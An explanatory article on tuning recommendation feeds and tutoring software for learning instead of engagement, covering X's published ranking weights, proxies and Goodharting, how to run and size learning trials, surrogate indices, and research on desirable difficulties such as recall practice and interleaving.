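# Optimising recommendation and tutoring systems for learning rather than engagement

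## Engagement signals, learning and proxies

Recommendation systems choose which posts, videos or articles a person sees, and tutoring systems choose what a student reads or practises next. The companies that run them mostly adjust both using engagement signals, the records that users leave behind, such as clicks, likes, minutes watched, ratings and return visits. These signals cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within seconds, but they don't show lasting gains in knowledge, such as whether someone still remembers a week later how compound interest works. Researchers in education, economics and computer science have therefore asked whether these systems could be optimised instead for learning, or for what users would endorse once they had thought about it.

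### How a feed ranks items

When someone opens a feed, the software first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the person follows, plus posts from strangers that resemble what the person has responded to before. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular person is to take each of a list of actions. The social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, names fifteen such actions in the description of its "For You" feed, among them liking, replying, following the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

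score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the company gives it. Unwelcome actions, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. The items with the highest scores go to the top, after some adjustments for variety. Instagram's feed uses the same kind of sum, which *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a value model.

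Much of each engagement prediction reflects the viewer's habits. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram, the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in general. A learner who has seldom responded to lessons will likewise tend to get a low prediction for the next one.

Outsiders have usually known the form of the weighted sum used to rank posts better than the weights themselves. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 points where the live system depended on a model, list or setting missing from the release. X added its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the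 link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published code.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. Some readers misread the formula when they divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the ranking at all.

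The table compares a 30-second clip of a dog stealing a birthday cake with a four-minute lesson on compound interest, both competing for the top slot in one viewer's feed. The weights are X's from August 2026, including 0.004 for each second of expected viewing. The predictions are invented, and the table leaves out most of the roughly sixty terms in the real sum.

| Signal | Weight | Clip: prediction | Clip: points | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points |
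|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 0.6% | 0.030 |
| Copied link | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 25 seconds | 0.100 | 50 seconds | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Total | | | 0.374 | | 0.210 |

The clip scores much higher than the lesson, although the viewer spends twice as long on the lesson. More than half of the clip's score comes from a 1% chance that the viewer copies the link. Setting the weight on viewing time to 0.011 per second would put the lesson first, but it would also raise the score of any rambling video that people leave running.

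X revises its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about a later release, a user called Mick says that a like now counts 0.708 and "not interested" counts −55.72. If those two values replace the ones in the table, the clip still leads, by 0.37 to 0.19.

None of the five rows concerns what the viewer knows afterwards. Suppose the platform could also predict whether the viewer will correctly answer a question about the video a week later, and estimated the chance at 1% for the clip and 15% for the lesson. A weight of 1.2 on that prediction would be enough to rank the lesson first. Adding the term is easy, but the prediction would be hard to train. A model learns to predict likes from enormous numbers of recorded likes, and feeds keep no comparable record of what viewers can still explain a week later.

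### Why platforms rank by engagement

A company can weight the sum however it wants. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), companies settled on engagement mainly because it brings people back. Cunningham wrote the essay for the Integrity Institute, whose members work on the safety of social platforms. It draws on experiments in which some users got a feed ranked by predicted engagement and others got an unranked one, usually with the newest posts first. The ranked feeds typically had 1% to 9% more daily active users over the long run, and their users spent 10% to 99% more time on the platform.

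Those ranges come without a full list of the experiments behind them. The best-documented evidence is from Meta's 2020 trials, where three months of chronological ranking cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A 2018 Facebook experiment found a 3% drop after ten days, and the drop was still growing. Neither result includes the effect on daily users, so the evidence on time spent is stronger than the evidence on return visits.

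According to Cunningham, executives care about engagement mainly as a means to user retention, the share of users who come back, and would give up a good deal of engagement for more retention. Instagram's practice fits this account. Chen and colleagues describe an automated search that tunes the weights on live traffic against a few top-level metrics, and they judge the rollout of their method across Meta's apps by its effect on sessions and daily active users. YouTube made a similar trade in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

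Retention corrects some of the faults of engagement as a signal. A click or a like records a first impression, and Cunningham compares ranking by such signals to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with attractive but bland fruit. One analysis of Facebook's most-viewed posts found that 60% to 80% failed basic checks each quarter, for instance because the account was anonymous or the content was copied. Disappointed users gradually leave, so Facebook demotes several types of clickbait, and in most cases its experiments confirmed that this raised retention.

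Cunningham also works out how much weight each signal should get. Let r be an item's effect on retention, e its predicted engagement and q its predicted quality, all on a standard scale and jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them). The best forecast of r is then

E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q)·e + (ρ_q − γρₑ)·q] / (1 − γ²)

where ρₑ and ρ_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and γ is their correlation with each other. Suppose that ρₑ is 0.3 and ρ_q is 0.1. If engagement and quality were unrelated, their weights would be 0.30 and 0.10. If they are negatively related, with γ at −0.3, the weights become 0.36 and 0.21. The more engaging items are then worse on average, so a platform that wants people to return should put about twice as much weight on quality.

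The formula would also give the weights for a feed designed to teach, if learning replaced retention as the goal. This would require knowing how strongly each signal correlates with learning, which means measuring learning in at least some users. Retention is no substitute for that measurement, because a person can open an app every day for a year and learn nothing from it.

### Two kinds of tutoring system

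Tutoring software has its own version of this problem, even though its users come to learn. The problem differs between the two main designs.

Exercise software chooses problems from a bank of questions, each labelled with the skills it requires. After every answer, it updates an estimate of what the student has mastered, then chooses the next question or moves the student on to a new topic. MATHia, a school mathematics program from Carnegie Learning, works broadly this way. Such software chooses from a limited list that people wrote in advance, and it keeps clear records of right and wrong answers, requests for hints and time taken. Its designers can tune it to keep students answering, to keep their answers correct, or to teach them until they no longer need it. These aims can call for different questions, since easy ones produce long runs of correct answers but may teach very little.

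With a language-model tutor such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, the student types a question or a half-finished solution, and a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, writes a reply. The tutor composes each reply rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it can offer a hint, ask a question back, work through a similar problem or give the answer. Developers shape these choices partly by training the model to maximise a reward, a number that scores each reply or conversation. If the reward is based on students' ratings, it may favour the wrong replies, because a student whose homework is due in an hour will probably prefer a reply that completes it.

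### Learning and assisted performance

Learning here means a lasting gain in what a person can recall or do without help. Assisted performance is how well the person does while the lesson, hints or AI tool are still available.

A driver who follows a satnav to a new workplace every morning for a month arrives on time each day, so their assisted performance is close to perfect. But when the phone dies, the driver has only a vague idea of the route. A colleague who studied a map at the start and took several wrong turns in the first week can now make the trip without thinking. Anyone who compared the two during that first week would have wrongly judged the satnav user to be the better learner.

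A tutoring system's logs contain plenty of early data on whether students solve problems correctly with hints on the screen, but they seldom show whether the same students can solve similar problems without help two weeks later. Measuring that requires a delayed unassisted test, given without the tool days or more after practice. Assisted performance is still useful. Someone who will always have a satnav may reasonably not care about knowing the route, and the same is true of some things people do with AI tools. But it is a mistake for a school or company to report assisted performance as learning.

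### Proxies, Goodharting and reflective welfare

A proxy is an easily measured substitute for the real goal, as clicks are for interest and correct answers during a lesson are for knowledge. Every large system needs proxies, because the real goal is usually slow or expensive to observe. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that proxies on social media are consistently skewed towards fast, emotional reactions. These are more frequent than considered reactions and easier to predict, so a model trained on behaviour learns mostly about them. The argument is theoretical, and Lerman offers it as a framework for research.

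Goodharting occurs when optimising a proxy makes it a less reliable measure of the goal. The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. A click is a fair sign of interest as long as nothing depends on it. Once YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that drew clicks, misleading thumbnails helped videos get recommended, and a click became a weaker sign that the viewer wanted the video. Some forms of Goodharting occur without anyone gaming the proxy. Goodharting differs from ordinary inaccuracy in that the proxy may look excellent in the data a company collects before it starts optimising.

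Reflective welfare is how well off a user is by their own considered judgement, rather than their momentary impulses. People can look at something without wanting more of it, as when drivers slow down to look at a crash. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* made much the same comparison when it welcomed the fact that the formula Twitter published in 2023 apparently left out viewing time, but the formula of August 2026 counts viewing time by the second.

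Some evidence suggests that impulse and judgement diverge on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers compared each user's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. The "For You" algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. A questionnaire about values is only a rough guide to reflective welfare, because a thoughtful person may want to read people they disagree with. Some platforms ask users more directly, through surveys about individual posts.

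Learning and reflective welfare are separate goals. Someone can decide on reflection that an evening of dog videos was what they needed, while someone else can learn a lot about a celebrity divorce and regret it. A recommendation feed has to serve both people. A tutoring system has an easier task because its users or their schools have already said that they want learning.

To tune these systems for either learning or engagement, designers must establish whether that goal can be measured and how long measuring it takes. No platform can test every user after every video, so designers also need a proxy that software can compute for each person and each item. They then have to find out what goes wrong when the system and the people who make content for it start optimising for that proxy.

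## How to measure whether users have learned

The most reliable way to find out whether a lesson or a feed teaches people is to give it to a randomly chosen group and later test everyone, including those who didn't get it. The result depends heavily on what the test contains, when people take it and how many take it.

### Designing the trial

The designer starts by writing down what users should be able to do afterwards, in terms specific enough to test. For example, "work out, without help, what £1,000 grows to in three years at 5% compound interest" is testable, while "understand compound interest" is too vague. Educators call a statement like the first an intended learning outcome.

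Everyone takes a short test before using the system. Some people will already know the material, and much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that existed at the start. An analyst can use the starting scores to remove that part of the spread.

Next, software randomly assigns each person to the new system or to a comparison group. The comparison group should do what they would otherwise do, such as use the current version of the feed or revise as normal, because a tutor that is better than nothing may still be no better than a textbook.

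Both groups then take a delayed unassisted test. The questions should be new, because people can remember an answer without knowing how to reach it. Some should resemble the practice questions but use different numbers. Others should be of a kind nobody practised, to check transfer, the ability to use knowledge in an unfamiliar task. For example, someone who practised on savings accounts might have to work out how fast a credit card debt grows. If scores rise only on the familiar questions, the system has probably taught a routine.

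The analysis should be by intention to treat, which means counting everyone in the group the software assigned them to, even people who never opened the app. Dropping the non-users would mean comparing the keenest members of one group with all the members of the other.

A recent trial in English secondary schools followed most of these steps. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor, with pupils in Years 9 and 10 who were revising science for their GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. A total of 929 pupils took the first test. Software then assigned each pupil to either Medly or 30 minutes a week of revision with any other resource. Four weeks later, 644 pupils took a second test of five new questions worth 35 marks. The trial had no delayed test or transfer test, so it measured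 short-term gains on the topics pupils had revised. Medly paid for the evaluation.

### Turning marks into effect sizes

Pupils with Medly scored 13.95 marks on average and the others scored 11.39, after adjustment for their first test. A gap of 2.56 marks means little to anyone who hasn't seen the test, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the spread of scores in a group:

effect size = (mean with the system − mean without it) / SD

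Harrison and colleagues report an effect of 0.33 standard deviations (SD), which implies that one SD was about 7.8 marks. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Medly pupil did better than about 63% of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.18 to 0.48 SD.

Effect sizes make different tests comparable, but they depend on who takes the test. Medly's advantage was 2.93 marks in both physics and biology, yet the effect size was 0.31 standard deviations in physics and 0.52 in biology. The biology pupils' scores were closer together, so the same difference in marks was a larger fraction of a standard deviation. A company that recruits students of similar ability can report a larger effect without teaching them any more.

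Some reports leave out the spread of scores. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with over 300 college students of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem instead of just answering it. Students with access scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam, while the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance. If students without access averaged 60 marks in microeconomics, a 15% gain is 9 marks. That would be a huge effect if the standard deviation was 10 marks, but a more ordinary one if it was 25.

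The measured effect of a programme depends on when users are tested. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) covers 87 randomised trials of programmes for children and adolescents. Each trial tested the same skill at the end of the programme and again at least six months later. Most effects shrank between the two tests. Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains at the later test, so an effect that falls from 0.30 to 0.10 SD has 33% persistence. The programme features examined in the paper explained only a small part of the variation in persistence.

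The size of the initial effect is more informative. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) found that it strongly predicted the effect a year later in trials of a preschool mathematics curriculum. An immediate test can therefore help to forecast the result of a delayed one, if the forecast allows for fadeout. Both studies concern children's programmes, and effects on adults using an app may fade at a different rate.

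### How many learners a trial needs

Small effects are easy to miss. The number of learners needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For an effect of 0.15 SD, the formula gives 698 learners per group.

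Testing users at the start of a trial as well as at the end reduces the number of people the trial needs. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the first score, the trial needs 1 − 0.7², or 51%, as many people as it would with only a final test.

| Effect to detect | Learners per group | Learners per group with a first test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | 63 | 33 |
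| 0.30 SD | 175 | 89 |
| 0.15 SD | 698 | 356 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 3,203 |

The bottom row matters because learning gains can fade. An effect of 0.15 SD at the end of a course may be only 0.05 SD a year later, and detecting the smaller effect takes nine times as many people. Trials that assign whole classes instead of individuals need even more people, because classmates tend to resemble one another.

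The Medly trial ended with just over 300 pupils per group. The width of its confidence interval suggests that it had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15 SD. A null result would therefore have been only weak evidence against a small benefit from Medly.

Learners also drop out. If 30% miss the final test, a trial that needs 698 per group has to start with about 1,000 in each. Recruiting more learners doesn't remove the bias that arises if those who leave differ from those who stay. In the Medly trial, 33.2% of the comparison group and 27.7% of the Medly group missed the second test. Medly's effect would look too large if the comparison pupils who left were mostly strong, and too small if they were mostly weak.

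### What educational recommenders optimise

Developers of educational recommenders, which suggest courses, exercises or reading to students, have seldom run trials like this. Askarbekuly and Luković (2024), in *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, screened 1,395 papers and analysed 28. Almost half of the 28 optimised the user's rating, the most common target. Systems either asked for ratings or inferred them from behaviour such as clicks. Only 12 papers optimised a measure of learning.

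Even those 12 offer limited evidence. Eight aimed at academic performance. The other four aimed at an estimated probability that the student had learned something, but none checked that estimate on real students. Two ran simulations and two had no evaluation. One of the simulated systems counted a concept as learned once a student had interacted with enough other learners. Across all 28 papers, five used formal assessment such as coursework, tests and quizzes, and one evaluated its educational recommender on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

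Askarbekuly and Luković suggest that researchers took both their algorithms and their targets from shopping and entertainment, where a good rating is closer to what the business wants. They also point to the work of writing learning outcomes and tests. University courses already have both, which may be why most of the systems that measured learning were built around a university course. The review left out conference papers, which make up much of what computer scientists publish, so its proportions describe journal articles better than the whole field.

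### Why heavier use does not prove learning

A company without test scores for a comparison group may cite usage as evidence of learning instead. In the Medly group, pupils who answered more questions scored higher on the final test, by 0.18 marks per extra question, even after adjustment for the first test. This association does not establish that getting pupils to answer more questions would raise their marks. If each question caused that gain, 50 extra questions would add 9 marks out of 35, more than three times the average benefit of having Medly.

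The more likely explanation is that pupils who answer more questions differ from the rest. A pupil who wants to become a doctor may do 40 questions on Medly, read the textbook and ask the teacher for help. Another, with the same score on the first test, may do five questions and stop. The first test measures what they knew at the start, but not how hard they would work over the next month. Harrison and colleagues therefore treat the link as a hypothesis. They are equally cautious about the larger effects that appear when the analysis includes only pupils who answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions.

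They suggest randomising encouragement. Suppose that Medly sent reminders to a random half of its users, and that the reminded pupils answered 30 questions on average instead of 20 and scored half a mark more. Each extra question would then be worth about 0.05 marks, much less than 0.18. (These numbers are invented.) The calculation assumes that reminders affect marks only through the extra questions. If a reminder also prompts pupils to open their textbooks, 0.05 is too high.

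### Choosing a short-term stand-in

A team that changes its software every two weeks can't wait three months for each test result, so it needs a proxy it can measure sooner.

The simplest candidate is an earlier version of the same outcome, such as an unassisted test after two days instead of three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who broadly agreed that such a measure is often hard to improve on. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that decisions at Netflix based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments, and concludes that being able to run more tests was worth the loss of reliability. The workshop experts were mostly concerned with outcomes such as user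 retention and revenue, but the idea suits learning well, since a two-day test already excludes help from the tool and comes after some of the fastest forgetting.

Teams can also combine several early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. One is a new experiment that records only short-term results. The other is older data on people whose short-term and long-term results are both available. From the older data, an analyst learns to predict the long-term outcome, and this prediction is the surrogate index. In the simplest case, the forecast for the new experiment is

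long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2)

where the b's are the weights from the older data. Suppose that each extra mark on an end-of-lesson quiz predicts 0.1 marks on a test three months later, and each extra mark on a two-day test predicts 0.6. A new tutor raises the quiz score by 2 marks and the two-day score by 0.5. The forecast is 0.2 + 0.3, or half a mark after three months.

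This forecast is valid under three conditions:

- The groups in the new experiment are comparable. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The system affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. A tutor that rehearses the quiz questions breaks this condition, because quiz scores rise without the knowledge that used to come with them. So does a tutor that gives students confidence which no quiz picks up.
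- The short-term measures predict the long-term outcome equally well in both sets of data. This may fail if the older data come from adults who chose to study and the new experiment is on schoolchildren who had no choice.

Using several measures makes the second condition more plausible, since coaching students for all of them at once is harder. But researchers cannot confirm the conditions from the two datasets alone. They also need at least some experiments in which they wait for the real outcome.

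Athey and colleagues ran such a check on a job-training programme in California. Their estimate from six quarters of early data came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. But when Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the method with the actual results of nine long trials in development economics, its estimates tended to be too low, though more precise. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* reports that programmes' early effects on children's skills correspond only modestly to their effects on adult life. A two-day test probably predicts what someone will remember in three months better than it predicts their career.

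### Comparing experiments instead of users

The weights in a surrogate index usually come from comparing users with one another, so differences in motivation can distort them. If motivation raises both quiz scores and later test scores, the quiz gets too much weight. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement and reduces long-term retention. Statisticians have proposed corrections for such hidden traits, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026). A team with enough past experiments can instead check whether the changes that affected the proxy also affected the outcome.

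The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that a video-lesson app is considering minutes watched as a proxy for marks on a delayed test. Four typical users watched 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes and scored 4, 5, 7 and 8 marks. The correlation is 0.99, and each extra minute goes with 0.14 more marks. The app has also run four experiments, with these invented results:

| Change to the app | Effect on minutes watched | Effect on next-day quiz (marks) | Effect on delayed test (marks) |
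|---|---|---|---|
| Play the next video automatically | +6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Add funny stories to the lessons | +3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stop halfway to ask a question | −4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Cut repetition | −5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Across the experiments, the effects on minutes watched and on delayed-test scores have a correlation of −0.97. Keen users watch more and learn more, but when a change got people to watch more, they learned less. If a new design adds 5 minutes, comparing users predicts a gain of 0.7 marks, while comparing experiments predicts a loss of about 0.3. The next-day quiz is a better proxy than minutes watched because the effects on it rise and fall with those on the delayed test.

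*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives a commercial example of the same reversal. People who click more also tend to buy more, but making an item more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. For this reason, the experts in the workshop preferred proxies learned from experiments. They cited a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods that compared users were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

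Comparing experiments has a trap of its own. By chance, the treatment group in an experiment may contain slightly more keen users. Its minutes and its test scores will then both be higher, even if the change did nothing. Over many experiments, this luck adds to the apparent relationship:

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues found that the slope relating a short-term to a long-term metric was about 50% steeper with one million participants per experiment than with 15 million. Tutoring trials often have a few hundred participants, so the distortion could be much worse.

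One remedy is to estimate the chance part and subtract it. Another is to split each experiment's participants at random, measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on learning in the other, and compare the two effects across experiments. If one half happens to include more keen users, that can't affect the measurement in the other half.

Subtracting the chance covariance can backfire when the aim is to choose among proxies. Provenzano (2026) gives a simple example in *The Noise Is the Signal*. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the long-term goal and a chance covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. A leads by 2.0 to 1.2 before subtraction and by 1.0 to 0.8 afterwards. The order is still right, but the gap is a quarter of the size and the uncertainty from having few experiments is unchanged, so telling A from B as reliably as before would take 16 times as many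 experiments. In simulations based on an archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, uncorrected estimates put pairs of proxies in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction.

This happened because, in that archive, proxies that tracked the goal closely across customers also tended to track it across experiments. In the video-lesson example, the two relationships have opposite signs, so leaving the chance errors in could make minutes watched look like a good proxy. A team should therefore use the split-half comparison to check which case applies before deciding whether to subtract the chance errors.

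The best proxy also depends on how much noise the next experiment will have, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) shows using experiments from a large recommendation system. A small trial has more noise, so it may need a sensitive measure such as a next-day quiz, while a large one can use a measure that is noisier but closer to the goal.

Most education companies run too few long trials to build a complex index. An index with ten components requires at least ten long experiments, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and weights learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, may mislead when applied to another, such as ranking. A small company would do better to choose one early unassisted test and check it against a delayed test in the few trials where it can wait for the results.

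### Testing learning in a general feed

All this assumes that someone has decided what users should learn. A general feed has no syllabus, and its users may not have come to learn anything. All four systems for informal learning in Askarbekuly and Luković's review optimised for user ratings.

A platform could begin with individual videos. Staff would choose a few hundred informative ones and write a question about the main point of each. Whenever the feed was about to show one of these videos, the software would either show it or skip it, at random and with equal probability. A week later, the app would put the question to both the people who were shown the video and those who weren't. If 60% of the first group answered correctly, that would mean little until the platform knew how many of the second group could do the same.

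A large platform can collect enough answers to measure learning. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% correct takes about 1,370 answers in each group. If one person in 20 replies, the platform has to ask about 27,500 people per group. The results may mislead if people who saw the video are more willing to answer because they recognise the topic, so the platform should check that response rates match between the groups. It should also ask each person about a given video only once, because answering a question can help someone remember.

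Researchers already use repeated randomisation of this kind in health apps and have begun to use it in teaching. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial with 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each session, software chose one of four review activities at random, a median of seven times per student. Repetition provides more information from a small class, but what a student learns in one session can carry over into the next and make the activities harder to compare. Students made less use of strong questions in the session after the class's favourite activity, and the design can't show whether that drop would have lasted. In a feed, carry-over matters less if each randomisation concerns a separate fact, since a video about volcanoes is unlikely to affect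 what a user knows about compound interest.

Comparing how much two feeds teach takes more than tests on single videos. The platform would have to give people different feeds for a month or more and then set them all the same test. If the questions come from videos that only the new feed promotes, its users will almost automatically score higher. A general knowledge test would be fairer but might miss nearly everything people learned, because one person may have spent the month learning to repair bicycles and another watching videos about the Ottoman Empire.

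OpenAI faces a similar difficulty with ChatGPT, which people use to study almost anything. Its measurement suite includes standard tests, given inside the product, of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. It also measures how accurately learners recall material from earlier conversations, a measure that a feed could adopt fairly directly. Automated graders judge whether a conversation helped someone learn, but their grades are proxies and need checking against tests that learners take without help. In March 2026 the company was studying the suite with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia.

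Users could also choose what they are tested on. Askarbekuly and Luković note that even when learning is open-ended, people can choose their own outcomes and record whether they reach them. The platform could ask each user to pick a few topics before the random assignment, then test them on those topics. The person repairing bicycles would get questions about gears and brakes whichever feed they had, and the platform wouldn't have to decide whether bicycles matter more than the Ottomans. Users who only want to relax could pick nothing, and the results would then apply only to people who wanted to learn something.

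## Why ease and satisfaction are poor guides to learning

Learners' own reports can be a poor measure of how much they have learned. In several well-known experiments, learners preferred the method that taught them less, and many still preferred it after being tested. Self-reports are appealing because a rating takes one tap, while a delayed unassisted test takes weeks. Students are also the only people present at every lesson, and most teachers would take it seriously if a student said that a class had taught them a lot.

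### Lectures and group work in Harvard physics

Louis Deslauriers, who teaches physics at Harvard, expected students to learn more by working on problems than by listening. But he told the Harvard Gazette that students often seemed to prefer "smooth-as-silk" lectures. So he, McCarty and colleagues measured both what students learned and what they felt they had learned, in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019).

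The experiment took up two consecutive classes in week 12 of an introductory mechanics course. The researchers ran it in two semesters, with a total of 149 students. Each semester, they randomly split the students into two groups with different instructors. For the class on static equilibrium, group A worked on problems while group B heard a lecture. For the class on fluids, the groups swapped methods. This crossover design let the researchers compare each student under both methods.

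Both versions used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around and asked questions. They then saw the same solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class explaining. Neither instructor saw the tests, and the person who wrote them saw only a list of learning objectives.

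At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They scored 0.46 SD higher after the active classes but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower.

The gain was roughly one extra question out of 12, and nobody knows how long it lasted, because students took the test straight after class. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report, in *College students often don't know when they're learning*, that people forget a star lecturer's material within an hour, but the experiment didn't test this. The lectures were also more passive than the course's usual ones, which included some quizzes and discussion.

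Deslauriers and colleagues think that fluency, the sense that something is going smoothly, misled the students. A good lecturer's solution is easy to follow, and students can easily mistake following it for being able to produce one. Students in the active class got stuck and took this as a sign that they weren't learning. Of 17 students interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration or confusion.

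The survey offers some support. Students who called the instructor effective reported 0.51 SD more felt learning, and once the analysis accounted for that opinion, the teaching method no longer predicted felt learning. But both answers came from the same short questionnaire, and a student in a good mood may have marked everything generously. An earlier experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues cite provides better evidence. Students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent or a halting lecturer. Those who saw the halting lecturer expected to remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

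The statistician Andrew Gelman suggests another explanation in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they’re learning less!* (2023). Struggling with a problem makes people aware of how much they don't know. On this view, students in the active class learned more and also had a more realistic idea of how much they still had to learn.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If students misread effort as a sign of poor learning, teachers should explain the mistake to them. Deslauriers and colleagues tried this with a 20-minute talk near the start of another course, and at the end of the semester over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. There was no comparison group, so a semester of active classes might have changed their minds without the talk. If confusion is the problem, Gelman's suggestion of ending each class with some straightforward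 exercises makes more sense. A tutoring app could try both the explanation and the exercises.

### Practice that feels worse and works better

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that makes practice harder but improves later recall or transfer. One well-studied example is trying to recall a text instead of rereading it.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 students two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. After reading each passage for seven minutes, students spent another seven minutes either rereading it or writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. Students who took the final test five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. Among those tested after two days, the order reversed, with 54% for rereading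 and 68% for recall practice. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%.

In a second experiment, 180 students had four practice periods with one passage. Before the final test, they predicted how well they would remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well).

| Practice periods | Times through the passage | Expected memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
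|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading, one recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least after a week. Their confidence had some basis, since they did know more after five minutes. An app that judged study methods by a quiz at the end of each lesson would also have wrongly favoured rereading.

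The same students' interest ratings, unlike their confidence ratings, favoured the better method. Those who only read the passage rated it 3.8 out of 7 for interest, against 4.6 from those who did the most recall. Boredom after 14 readings is a likely reason. A designer relying on ratings could therefore have picked either method, depending on which question they asked.

Extra exposure to the material can't explain the benefit of recall practice in this experiment, because the rereaders saw the whole passage again while the others saw only what they managed to write. Roediger and Karpicke discuss several explanations that could all be true. One is that a later test requires people to retrieve what they know, which recall practice rehearses and rereading doesn't. Another is that retrieving a fact may connect it to other things the person knows, giving them more ways to recall it.

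Mixing different kinds of examples is another desirable difficulty. Someone learning to recognise painters' styles could study one artist at a time (blocked practice) or switch between artists (interleaved practice). Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, expected blocked practice to work better, because seeing an artist's paintings together should make the style easier to spot.

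In one experiment, 120 students saw six landscapes by each of 12 artists, for three seconds a painting. Half of the artists were shown in blocks, one artist at a time, and the other half were mixed together. The students then had to name the artist of paintings they had never seen. In the first round of the test, they got 61% right for the mixed artists and 35% for the blocked ones. When asked afterwards which order had helped more, 78% of the students said blocked practice was as good as mixed practice or better, although 78% had done better with mixed practice.

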